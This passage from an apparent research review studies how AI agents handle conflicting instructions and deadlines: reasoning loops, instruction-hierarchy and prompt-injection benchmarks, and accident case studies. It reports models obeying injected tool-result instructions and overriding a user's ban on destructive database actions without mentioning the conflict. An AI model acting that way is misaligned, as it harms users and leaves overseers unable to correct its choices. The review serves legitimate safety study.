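Davidson made 210,000 artificial social media posts that differed in the slur they contained, if any, and in topic, swearing, the author's race and gender, replies and likes. Each person saw 15 random pairs and chose the post more likely to break a hate speech policy modelled on that of X, formerly Twitter. Davidson recorded the time to the first click. The models then judged the same pairs. Davidson ranked the types of language by how offensive people find them. The gap between two posts ran from 0, when both used the same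 type, to 6, when one had no slur and the other a racist one. When the gap is small, the type of language, which is the easiest basis for choosing, gives little or no reason to pick either post.

People took about 31 percent longer on pairs with a gap of 0 than on other pairs. The models' chains of thought were from 51 percent longer (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306 percent longer (Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B). On pairs with no slur, people took 69 percent longer than on pairs with the widest gap, Gemini's chains of thought were 109 percent longer, and Qwen's were about eleven times as long. Pairs with a small but nonzero gap also had an effect. xAI's Grok 4 used more than ten times as many tokens to choose between a homophobic and a racist post as on pairs with the widest gap, while people took only 26 percent longer.

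The models' token counts predict human decision times poorly for single decisions, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.19, but averages over all pairs with the same combination of slurs correlate at 0.85 to 0.93. A long chain of thought is therefore good evidence that a *type* of case is close, but weak evidence that a particular case is. On the fifth of pairs where a model wrote most, it agreed with the human judge 51 to 63 percent of the time, not far from chance, compared with 75 to 95 percent on the fifth where it wrote least.

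For a deadline, the spread of the times matters more than the averages. Human times had a single peak and were roughly log-normal, a shape in which very long times are more common than under an exponential decline. If one person's times for one pair of posts had this shape, the drift-diffusion model would understate the risk of a very late decision. But Davidson's figures pool many people and many pairs, and include time spent reading the posts and moving the mouse, so they can't show whether the model does so.

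For five of the six models, the distribution of token counts did not have a single peak. Several seemed to have two, one for short chains of thought and one for long. Davidson warns that a single process could produce two peaks if some pairs were easy and others hard. Either way, a cap based on a model's average would be misleading. For example, Qwen 3.5 9B averaged 2,101 tokens per pair, with a standard deviation of 2,573.

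People and models may differ more when a problem is too hard for them than when the options are closely matched. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) contrasts people, who stop spending time on hard items, with reasoning models, which keep working on them. Giving up early is a crude default action, but it at least avoids missing the deadline.

### Right, wrong or unfinished

Many evaluations do not show which runs a token cap cut off before the model answered. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats each response as ending with a correct or an incorrect answer, whichever comes first, unless the cap cuts it off. A response cut off at 8,000 tokens would have run longer without the cap, but the data do not show how much longer.

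Measuring accuracy only among finished responses can make a system look much better than it is. If 60 of 100 runs finish by the deadline and 54 of those are right, accuracy among finished runs is 90 percent, but the operator gets a right answer in only 54 percent of all runs. The other 46 runs are six wrong choices and 40 cases of indecision, which need different remedies.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count the items in lists, some of which were too long for them to count reliably. On those long lists, the median chain of thought was about 2,100 tokens when the answer was correct, 2,700 when it was wrong and 6,400 when the model returned no number. Nearly all the runs that returned no number ended at the token cap. In some of them, the model had reached the correct count, dropped it and started counting again.

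### Repeating text and endless reconsidering

Researchers often call such runs loops, but they use the word for two different things, which *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates. In *persistent looping*, a model keeps repeating identical content and does not stop by itself within its budget. In *excessive reflection*, it keeps returning to the same issues in new words and adds little new. Zhang and colleagues also note that people can deliberately provoke overlong reasoning.

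Most automatic tests for looping count only repeated text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as a loop if the same sequence of 30 units of text appears at least 20 times. *Right On Q* (2026) requires about eight consecutive repetitions of a sentence or other unit, or a stuck stretch of about 1,000 characters. It excludes second-guessing in different words, "however unproductive".

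That exclusion leaves out the behavior that most resembles human indecision. *NeuReasoner* (2026) classifies this behavior as "strategy oscillation", in which a model switches back and forth between two approaches without ruling either out. An agent that keeps alternating between reasons to continue a migration and reasons to stop it would fit this description, but a test for repeated text would miss it.

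The definition of a loop can greatly change how many are found. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts a response as a loop if it has more than 20 phrases of self-correction, repeated step headings or many duplicate paragraphs. By this test, 56.8 percent of the model Qwen3-8B's responses to a 2025 mathematics competition, the AIME, were loops. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found loops in 3.3 percent of Qwen3-8B's responses to the same competition. Different settings may explain part of the gap. But the broader test also flags successful responses. Of the responses it counted as loops, 25.9 percent were correct, compared with 16.1 percent of the others.

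### How a loop starts

Duan and colleagues built a set of 700 problems that tend to produce loops, including long divisions, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They found loops of repeated digits in every kind of model they tested. Loops of repeated statements occurred mainly in reasoning models, usually after the model could not find a solution but kept going. The text before such a loop contains many words like "But" and "Wait". The model's internal states begin to cycle while it is still repeating the same ideas in different words.

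The repetition then reinforces itself, because much of the model's attention goes to the most recent text, and once that text is repetitive, more of the same becomes the most likely continuation. Duan and colleagues measured how widely the model's probability was spread across possible next tokens and found that, at the start of the loop, nearly all of it abruptly concentrated on a single token.

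Pipis and colleagues trace the original error to imperfect training. They trained small models on a network in which several branches lead out from a central point and only one ends at the goal. In the training examples, a walker at the centre takes the correct branch 70 percent of the time and goes back to the start 30 percent of the time. If there are five branches and the model cannot learn which is correct, it spreads the 70 percent over all five, or 14 percent each. Going back to the start still has 30 percent, so it becomes the most likely move.

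The model's next move depends on how the operator picks tokens. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely one, so this model goes back to the start every time, although the walker in its examples usually moved forward. Random sampling picks each move in proportion to its probability, so the model sometimes tries a branch. Pipis and colleagues found a second cause that can operate even when no step is hard. If several moves are about equally good, small training errors make the model favour one of them, and the same errors recur whenever a similar choice comes up.

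### Greedy decoding, random sampling and long failures

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, measured how much randomness helps. They looked at failed attempts on the 2025 AIME and counted a loop whenever a model repeatedly resumed from a step that it had already rejected. Their random method, nucleus sampling, draws from only the more likely tokens. The models are three sizes of a Qwen model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1:

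| Model size | Failed attempts with a loop, greedy | Failed attempts with a loop, random |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

Pipis and colleagues counted repeated text in all attempts, not only failed ones. They also found that loops are more common with greedy decoding, in smaller models and on harder problems. Under greedy decoding, the loop rate was 76 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 37 percent for the 32-billion one. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped on 51 percent of attempts at hard problems and 13 percent at easy ones. High randomness removed most of the repeated text, but the small models still wrote much longer responses than the larger model they had learned from. Pipis and colleagues call randomness a stopgap because it gets a model out of a loop without teaching it the missing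 step.

A model can use up its budget without repeating any text. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's responses to hard problems fell into two groups by length. Of the responses that ended within 2,000 tokens, 88 percent were right, compared with 0.6 percent of those that ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model. When researchers rearranged the text of mathematics problems in a particular pattern, the model wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got none right.

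Giving Lee's model 25,000 tokens instead of 10,000 would produce hardly any more right answers, whereas in the flip-flops that followed the exponential law, every extra nanosecond cut the failure rate by the same factor. Length does not cause the model's failures by itself, since hard problems tend to produce both long responses and wrong ones. But when Lee and colleagues compared responses of similar length, the wrong ones still recalculated the same numbers more often, at about three times the rate in the shortest group.

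Some of these failures are measurable vacillation. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) counted the provisional answers that the model gpt-oss-20b reached before its final one. On one set of mathematics problems, the median chain of thought was 252 tokens long when there were no provisional answers and over 1,000 when there were more than six. Lee and colleagues describe runs in which the Nemotron model found the right answer and abandoned it, often several times, then hit its limit without giving any answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also found chains of thought that moved from a right answer to a wrong one.

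Stopping such a run at 01:59 and taking the leading option, as the earlier scheduler did, would produce an answer on time, but the answer would depend on where in the cycle the run stopped. This is harmless when the options really are almost equally good, but a mathematics problem has only one right answer, however often the model switches between answers.

### Newer and larger models

Many of the highest loop rates come from small models, and some of the models are now old. Duan and colleagues found no loops on ordinary tests in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On 700 problems designed to cause loops, the two models looped on about 5 percent with reasoning switched on, nearly always by repeating digits. They repeated statements on only 0.29 percent. The worst model in the comparison, with 7 billion parameters, looped on 62 percent.

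More recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also rarely repeat themselves. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found loops in 1.0 percent of responses from DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.9 percent from GLM 5.1 and none from Kimi K2.6. In some chains of thought, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote as though time were short, although neither the problem nor the instructions mentioned a limit.

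Long, fruitless reasoning has continued even after models stopped looping. *OEIS-Equiv* (2026) asked recent models to prove that pairs of programs compute the same number sequence, at the highest reasoning setting and with a limit of 128,000 tokens. The median response ranged from 60,800 to 114,000 tokens across models. Most responses ended before the limit, and nearly all of them failed. Even on 21 tasks that a one-line script can prove, the medians ranged from 36,700 to 71,000 tokens, most of the tasks were not solved by any model, and no response reached the limit. Because the models mostly made wrong choices before reaching the limit, a higher one would not have helped.

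Some of Anthropic's models can circle in a different way, after their reasoning has settled on an answer. The model writes a different number or word from the one it reached, comments on the mistake and then makes it again. Anthropic describes this behaviour in a section of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the company's later report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of about 0.01 percent of training transcripts, roughly 70 percent lower than for Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers but occasionally gives an empty answer.

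No one seems to have published loop rates for the strongest closed models of late 2026. Judging by the trend, their rates are probably low on ordinary problems, but even at a rate of one in ten thousand, an operator who runs a thousand migrations a night would have a stuck agent about every ten days.

### Whether a loop is indecision

An agent that is looping at 02:00 has not settled on an option, so judged by its result, it is indecisive. The mechanism is nearly the opposite of the one in the proofs. A small disturbance ends a flip-flop's metastable balance, but a looping model is in a stable state. Each repetition makes the next more likely, and the loop usually continues after a small disturbance. This is why loops of digits persist even with a good deal of random sampling, as Duan and colleagues found.

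The triggers also differ. Lamport's proof concerns near ties, whereas loops become more common as problems get harder, and a hard problem may have one right answer with no close alternative. Conversely, the posts in Davidson's study were often nearly tied, yet the models generally wrote more and then chose.

The stretch of text before a loop is a better match for a circuit near its balance point. The model goes back and forth, many of its next words are uncertain, and a small change could send the text either way. But the proofs don't cover decisions based on stored numbers, so they don't require even this stretch to be long. Unlike a circuit's balance point, which no engineering can remove, long reasoning is a habit that training produced, so better training can shorten it.

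### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that varies the balance between two conflicting instructions in small steps and measures how long an agent takes to decide. Such an experiment would be needed to learn whether the conflict slows an agent down near a tie. Researchers have focused much more on which instruction a model follows. Davidson's offensiveness gap comes closest to what is needed, but it has only seven levels, comes from people's judgements rather than the model's own, and concerns two posts under one instruction.

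The migration would make a suitable test. The operator's order to finish tonight and the user's request to stop if the error rate "looks too high" would stay the same, while the reported error rate would vary from 0 to 5 percent in steps of 0.01 percentage points. A number suits this purpose better than wording because it can be changed in small, equal steps. Fifty runs at each of the 501 rates would take about 25,000 runs, fewer than Davidson collected from each model. The error rate at which the agent stopped in half its runs would be its balance point, and the experimenter could then test smaller steps around it. Runs that hit the token cap should count as unfinished, as *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* recommends, because dropping them would remove the cases being studied.

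If the agent behaved like a person in the drift-diffusion model, its average decision time would rise to a plateau at the balance point, and the share of runs still going would fall exponentially over time. An operator could then choose a deadline much as a chip designer does. If the agent behaved like the Nemotron model on hard problems, a second group of runs would end only at the cap, and extra time would be wasted on them. The runs might also take the same time at every rate, in which case near ties would not explain why agents are late.

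The experimenter should also repeat the test with greedy decoding, on hardware that reproduces its arithmetic exactly. Each rate then needs only one run, so the experimenter can test rates in much finer steps. This could reveal isolated bad inputs, such as a rate of 1.99 percent at which the agent runs to its cap, even though it answers promptly at 1.98 and 2.00 percent.

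## Experiments on language models given conflicting instructions

Researchers have often measured which conflicting instruction a language model follows, but they rarely time how long it takes to choose. Their experiments indicate which of the four failures is most likely, and how easily the wording or order of the instructions changes the outcome.

### How developers rank instructions

A language model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each marked with its source. The *system message* contains the operator's instructions, user messages contain requests, and tool messages contain what the agent's tools return, such as a file or a web page. Developers train models to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool messages. This order is called an *instruction hierarchy*. One purpose of it is to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an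 instruction in a page or file that the agent will read.

OpenAI publishes its priority order in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Every instruction has an authority level, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026 but kept the basic order. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also gives the most weight to Anthropic, then operators, then users, though not as a strict order.

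A ranking determines which instruction takes priority in a conflict, but the model must first judge whether the instructions conflict. In the migration, a strict ranking puts the operator's order to finish tonight first. The ranking doesn't help the agent decide whether an error rate of 2 percent "looks too high".

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI leaves hard cases such as near ties to the model, asking it to use good judgment in situations that the instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but criticized many of its new examples. Mowshowitz thinks their answers are too overdetermined to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

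A ranking of sources also can't settle a conflict between two instructions of equal rank. Zhang and colleagues add a rule for their own tests that the later instruction wins. This works well when a user has changed their mind, but it can give the wrong result. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of unread emails without the senders' names, and then asks who sent one of them. The user may have dropped the privacy request or forgotten it.

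### The same words in different places

A model may ignore a system message because of the message's position in the conversation, the role the software gives it, or the label in its text. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these three factors separately while keeping the wording of each instruction fixed. Their 1,080 scenarios each contain a task and up to five mutually exclusive instructions. In one scenario, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each give a different naming style for data fields, such as `camelCase` or `snake_case`. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, followed the tool result, which ranks lowest in the usual hierarchy.

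A program determines the model's choice from its actions. If the instructions disagree about which tool to use, the choice is the first tool the model calls. If they disagree about where to save a file, the choice is the first location the model writes to. The program separately records replies that follow none of the instructions or give two answers. The study covers nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 publicly downloadable models, most of them tested with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 settings.

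Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions in the same message, 72 to 95 percent followed the first. When Laddha and colleagues put the same two instructions in separate messages, that share fell to between 23 and 63 percent, and in 16 of the 26 settings most of these replies followed the later message. An operator can therefore reverse many of these choices by splitting a message in two.

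The operator's instruction, placed first in the system message, should override anything that comes later. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models followed it in only 6 to 17 percent of conflicts, and the newer Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42 percent. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed it in 63 and 76 percent. OpenAI trained those models to rank the operator above the user, which may explain the difference, though the model families differ in other ways too.

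In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the operator's instruction less often when it was in the system message than when the same words came in a user message that labelled them as operator policy. The gap appeared in all 26 settings and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The system role itself may not be the cause, because the software also writes the tool descriptions into the system message, next to the operator's instruction.

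A Qwen model would thus probably follow the user's later "stop" over the operator's "finish tonight". That might be better for the migration, but the model could also follow a stray line in a tool result for much the same reason.

Laddha and colleagues also varied the number of instructions in a message from 2 to 12 and found no effect that held across the model families, although they had only ten sets of instructions for this test. Conflicts among three or more instructions are harder to predict. Tang and colleagues point out that a model's priorities can be circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) and can change with the context. Testing instructions in pairs would reveal the circle but not which instruction wins when all three are present. In Laddha's three-way and five-way conflicts, even a forecast based on past results for the same sources in the same order was right about the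 winner in only 44 to 70 percent of replies.

### Two levels and twelve levels

Larger proprietary models handle simple rankings much better. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions at two levels. In some, a user asks the model to break a rule in the system message, for example by saying a forbidden word. In others, a tool result contains an instruction that the user never gave, such as one to close other customers' support tickets. On average, the models followed the higher-ranking instruction in 84.6 percent of the first kind of conflict and 69.6 percent of the second.

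The models' performance was very uneven, which the averages don't show. The models refused to close other customers' tickets 94 percent of the time, but when a tool result told them to answer in a different language, they resisted only 46 percent of the time. When the system message prohibited all tool calls, they complied only 53 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when it prohibited a single tool.

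Zhang and colleagues tested models on instructions with up to 12 levels of priority. Their benchmark has 853 tasks, half of them programming problems. A typical programming task comes with 12 instructions on style, such as whether to indent with tabs or spaces, each with a random priority number. The model must write working code that follows the highest-priority instruction in each group of conflicting ones. Each task has an average of about ten conflicts and six instructions that the model must follow.

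Four models appear in both benchmarks:

| Model | System over user (McCauley) | User over tool (McCauley) | Up to 12 levels (Zhang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 39.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 33.2% |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.7% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 32.7% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the many-level benchmark, 42.7 percent. All five models date from the first months of 2026, and later ones may do better. Zhang and colleagues contrast their results with the score of over 99 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on two-level tests, but GPT-5 is an earlier model and those tests covered narrow tasks, such as refusing to reveal the system message. The table is a fairer comparison because each row shows results for a single model.

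Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a model passes a many-level task only if it gets everything right. If it obeyed each of six winning instructions 86 percent of the time, independently, it would obey all six in only 40 percent of tasks. Flawed tasks cannot explain most of the drop, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model could score at least about 80 percent.

Conflict itself also makes the tasks harder. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions the same and added losing ones. Going from no conflicts to as many as 11 lowered accuracy by 7 to 24 percentage points. The smallest drop was for a small Qwen model that started low, and the largest was for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Laddha found no such consistent decline in a test with up to 12 instructions, perhaps because it used few sets of instructions and much weaker models.

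### Changes that should make no difference

In one version of the many-level benchmark, each instruction carries a number such as 91, and the instruction with the higher number wins. Zhang and colleagues shifted these numbers by at most 3 without changing their order, so the right answers stayed the same. Yet between 4 and 17 percent of the programming results switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The figure was 16 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Overall scores barely changed because the switches went both ways. Some switches might have occurred even with identical prompts, if the models don't always answer the same prompt in the same way.

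Switching from ranks, where 1 takes priority over 2, to scores, where the higher number takes priority, lowered the results of GPT-5.4 and Opus by about 8 percentage points each on the programming tasks. But it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the whole benchmark by 4 points.

The two-out-of-three trade-off makes some switches on tiny changes of input unavoidable at near ties. It does not make switches unavoidable when the rankings are 91 over 80 and 92 over 79, since both have a clear winner. An operator who has tested a conflict once, with one wording, therefore knows little about what the agent will do after a minor edit to the prompt.

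Stating the priorities and letting the model reason helps. Laddha and colleagues tagged instructions with priority numbers and found that, among replies that followed one of the instructions, reasoning raised the largest Qwen 3.5 model's compliance with the priorities from 76 to 95 percent. When they also counted replies that followed neither instruction, no model reached 95 percent compliance, even with only two priority levels.

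### Two sources with no ranking between them

Some conflicts are between instructions that no hierarchy ranks. An agent may have a *memory*, which stores what it has learned about a user, and a *skill*, a file in which a developer describes how to do a task. Software often inserts both into the same part of the prompt. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) argues that neither should always take precedence. An agent that always follows the skill can't adapt to its user, while one that always follows memory may repeat an outdated practice.

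Pandey wrote 52 scenarios, each with one contradiction, and tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on them in 1,383 runs. The models differed most when a skill required an action that the user's memory prohibited. In one pair of instructions that closely resembles the migration, the memory prohibits the agent from ever migrating an external database without the user's approval, while the skill requires it to migrate at once if the database's structure doesn't match what the software expects. Across such cases, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B followed the skill 97 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B followed the memory 72 percent of the time and usually didn't take the action.

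Order mattered here too. When Pandey moved the skill closer to the user's task, all three models followed it 6 to 28 percentage points more often in conflicts about facts and procedures. In conflicts about answer format, the two Llama models followed it less often, and Pandey has no explanation for the reversal.

Pandey then added a directive that the skill takes absolute precedence. The directive raised the two larger models' compliance in nearly every type of conflict, but they still went against it in up to 17 percent of their decisions in a given type. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, went against it in about 60 percent of its decisions on facts and procedures.

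The directive also made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to perform actions that the user had prohibited. It did so in 90 percent of runs, up from 28 percent without the directive. The directive mentioned neither safety nor permission, so an operator who added it to resolve conflicting instructions about file formats could unknowingly override a user's ban on deleting a database.

### Choosing without telling anyone

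Agents rarely announce a conflict between instructions, although a user who knew of it could correct a bad choice in time. In Laddha's experiments, at most 2.9 percent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. The figure comes from a keyword search, which may miss unusual wordings.

Pandey also found that the model rarely mentioned the conflict. Over all 1,383 runs, it mentioned the conflict or explained its choice in 5.1 percent, stopped to ask in 5.9 percent, and did neither in 89 percent. The format of tool calls partly explains this. In 887 runs the model acted by calling a tool, and in 98.8 percent of those it wrote no text. A tool call contains a command and its settings, with no natural place to report a disagreement.

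In the migration, the first sign of such a choice might be the missing database. Someone watching the agent's messages would see nothing unusual beforehand, so a monitor would have to look for the conflict in the instructions themselves. Pandey suggests comparing the memory with the skill before the model receives either, and asking the user about any contradiction. Vague wording can produce near ties in that comparison too, but the comparison happens earlier, when there is probably still time to ask.

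### Agents that must name the same winner

In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) measured how often conflicts between agents produce split decisions. In their simulation, two to six robots move around a grid with obstacles, and each must reach a different goal. A language model chooses each robot's goal. The robots exchange their rankings of the goals once, and whenever several want the same goal or square, each independently names the robot that should have it.

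Suppose robots 1 and 2 both want goal G. Robot 1 is 3 steps from G and 5 from the alternative, H. Robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If robot 1 takes G, the pair needs 8 steps to finish, because robot 2 must walk to H. If robot 2 takes G, both finish within 5 steps. The robots therefore do best if both name robot 2 for G, even though robot 1 is closer to it.

If the robots name different winners, they wait one step and try again, with the candidates listed in reverse order. If they still disagree, they wait another step and a random draw decides. Seven models faced 8,511 conflicts in all:

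| Model | Agreement on the first attempt | Conflicts that needed a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% |

A fixed rule that the robot with the lowest number always wins would have produced no disagreements. But this rule ignores distances, and when Sinishaw and colleagues ran it from the same initial rankings, the robots took 0.3 to 2.8 steps longer on average, depending on the model. The choice is between a small chance of a split decision and a somewhat worse result every time. A split decision makes the robots wait a step or two in the simulation, but in the migration it could lose the customers' orders.

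The setup favours agreement because all the robots in a trial use the same model, receive the same map and distances, and know that the others are identical to them. In a real system, two components might run different models or read the error rate a second apart. Sinishaw and colleagues report agreement only by model, so it is unclear whether the robots disagreed more often when two assignments were almost equally good.

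The random draw ends a disagreement after two attempts, but only because every robot accepts the same draw. If each robot tossed its own coin, the results could differ. In a real network, one component would have to make the draw and send the result to the others. The message might arrive late or never, which is the difficulty Fischer and colleagues identified.

### How often models stall

In most of the errors in these experiments, the model decides in time but follows a lower-ranked instruction. Indecision appears less common, but the usual way of reporting results hides some of it.

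Laddha and colleagues calculate most of their rates only from replies that followed one of the instructions. When they count every complete reply, the share that followed the operator drops from 76 to 51 percent on the larger gpt-oss model and from 63 to 35 percent on the smaller one. These figures imply that about a third of the larger model's replies and 45 percent of the smaller one's followed neither instruction, compared with around 16 percent for the largest Qwen 3.5 model. Some of those replies may have contained a question to the user, which the keyword search for hedging would have missed because it covered only replies that followed an instruction.

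Pandey's results fit this pattern, since 79 of the 82 runs in which a model stopped to ask were by GPT-OSS-20B. If nobody replies, the default action determines whether asking does any harm. Pandey's scoring doesn't distinguish asking from refusing, because a model that doesn't take a prohibited action counts as having followed the memory in both cases.

McCauley and colleagues treat an empty reply as a failure, even if the model had already used its tools correctly, so indecision and disobedience lower the score equally. But a refusal can count as a success if the higher-ranking instruction was a prohibition. Laddha and colleagues leave out replies that hit the length limit, which are the closest thing in their study to a missed deadline.

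The experiments show vacillation only in the models' reasoning. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models typically wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning and settled each conflict in a single pass. The largest Qwen 3.5 model wrote about 7,000. It drafted code and then repeatedly rechecked every instruction, which added thousands of tokens without changing the final answer. It ranked only ninth in accuracy. None of the experiments tracks whether an agent starts one action, reverses it and starts again, as the migration agent did between 01:40 and 01:51.

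Nearly all the instructions in these tests also contradict each other outright. For example, a field name can't be in two styles at once. The model therefore doesn't have to weigh evidence of varying strength or decide whether the instructions conflict. The tests measure how well models apply a ranking, which is the easier half of the migration agent's job.

None of these experiments sets a time limit in seconds. Sinishaw and colleagues measure time in steps on the grid, and no steps pass while the models think. The nearest substitute for a deadline is a setting that controls how much a model reasons. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 percent with reasoning off and 60.9 percent at the high setting. An operator who limits reasoning to be sure of an answer by 02:00 may therefore get one on time that breaks at least one of the instructions it should have followed.

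## Accident investigations involving conflicting commands or unsettled decisions

Accident investigators can often reconstruct a decision to the second, which no one attempted in the experiments on language models. Three accidents each involved choosing between a few actions by a hard deadline. Near Überlingen in Germany, a flight crew received two opposite commands. In Tempe, Arizona, a test car's software kept relabelling a pedestrian. In Valhalla, New York, a driver stopped at a railway crossing and then moved into the path of a train.

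### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was handling both while a colleague rested. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. If two aircraft get too close, their TCAS computers coordinate to command one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call these commands resolution advisories.

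Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The pilot pushes the control column forward; in the same second, TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent |
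| 34 | | The pilot begins to descend |
| 33 | The copilot points out that TCAS says to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 30 | The pilot pulls the column, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it | |
| 27 | The pilot pushes the column forward again | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
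| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 1 | The pilot pulls the column back abruptly and applies full thrust | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | All 71 people on the two aircraft die |

This was a split decision, with one crew following TCAS and the other following the controller. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If both had relied on the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below it. Each crew reached a clear decision, as each of the spacecraft's parallel synchronizers did, but together the decisions put both aircraft at the same height.

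The Tupolev's pilot also wavered, easing off the descent for three seconds, possibly because of the copilot's question. The controller's second message ended the discussion, and the crew kept descending even though the controller had said the other aircraft was to their right and the copilot could see it on the left of the TCAS display.

The Tupolev crew's manuals conflicted on which command to obey. The operations manual described keeping a lookout and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's TCAS guide, available in Russian and English, required pilots to follow an advisory without delay, even if it contradicted a controller, unless they invoked emergency authority. But it also described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator told its pilots never to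 manoeuvre against an advisory.

In its guidance, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) expected pilots to respond to an advisory within five seconds, which left them no time to work out which document took priority. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the controller's late instruction and the staffing at Zurich.

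In the part of its analysis reproduced in *Investigation Report May 2004*, the BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure was for a crew to follow the advisory at once and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to get out of the way, and TCAS only makes sense if crews everywhere comply with it. ICAO had already changed its procedures in November 2003 so that pilots follow an advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, said advisories override everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

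The system's logic changed too. Eight seconds before the collision, the two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate with less than 100 feet of height between them, yet TCAS was still issuing a climb command to the Tupolev and a descend command to the Boeing. The later version 7.1 is better at detecting when one crew is not following its advisory, and can then reverse the commands. Europe required it on existing airliners from December 2015. The new logic has to distinguish a crew that is disobeying from one that is only slow to respond, using measurements that vary continuously, such as vertical speed, so the evidence for each can still be almost equal.

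The record shows little sign of a near tie at Überlingen. The commands were plain opposites, and the instructor's reason for following the controller agreed with the aircraft's manual. Nobody had to weigh how strongly each command applied. The commands arrived within seconds of each other, and the crew might have acted differently if the TCAS command had come first. But the cockpit recording supports the simpler explanation that the two crews had learned different priority orders.

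### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never classified her as a pedestrian.

The system predicted an object's path from its *tracking history* (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and a goal typical of its class. For example, the system assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its tracking history and began a new one.

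| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
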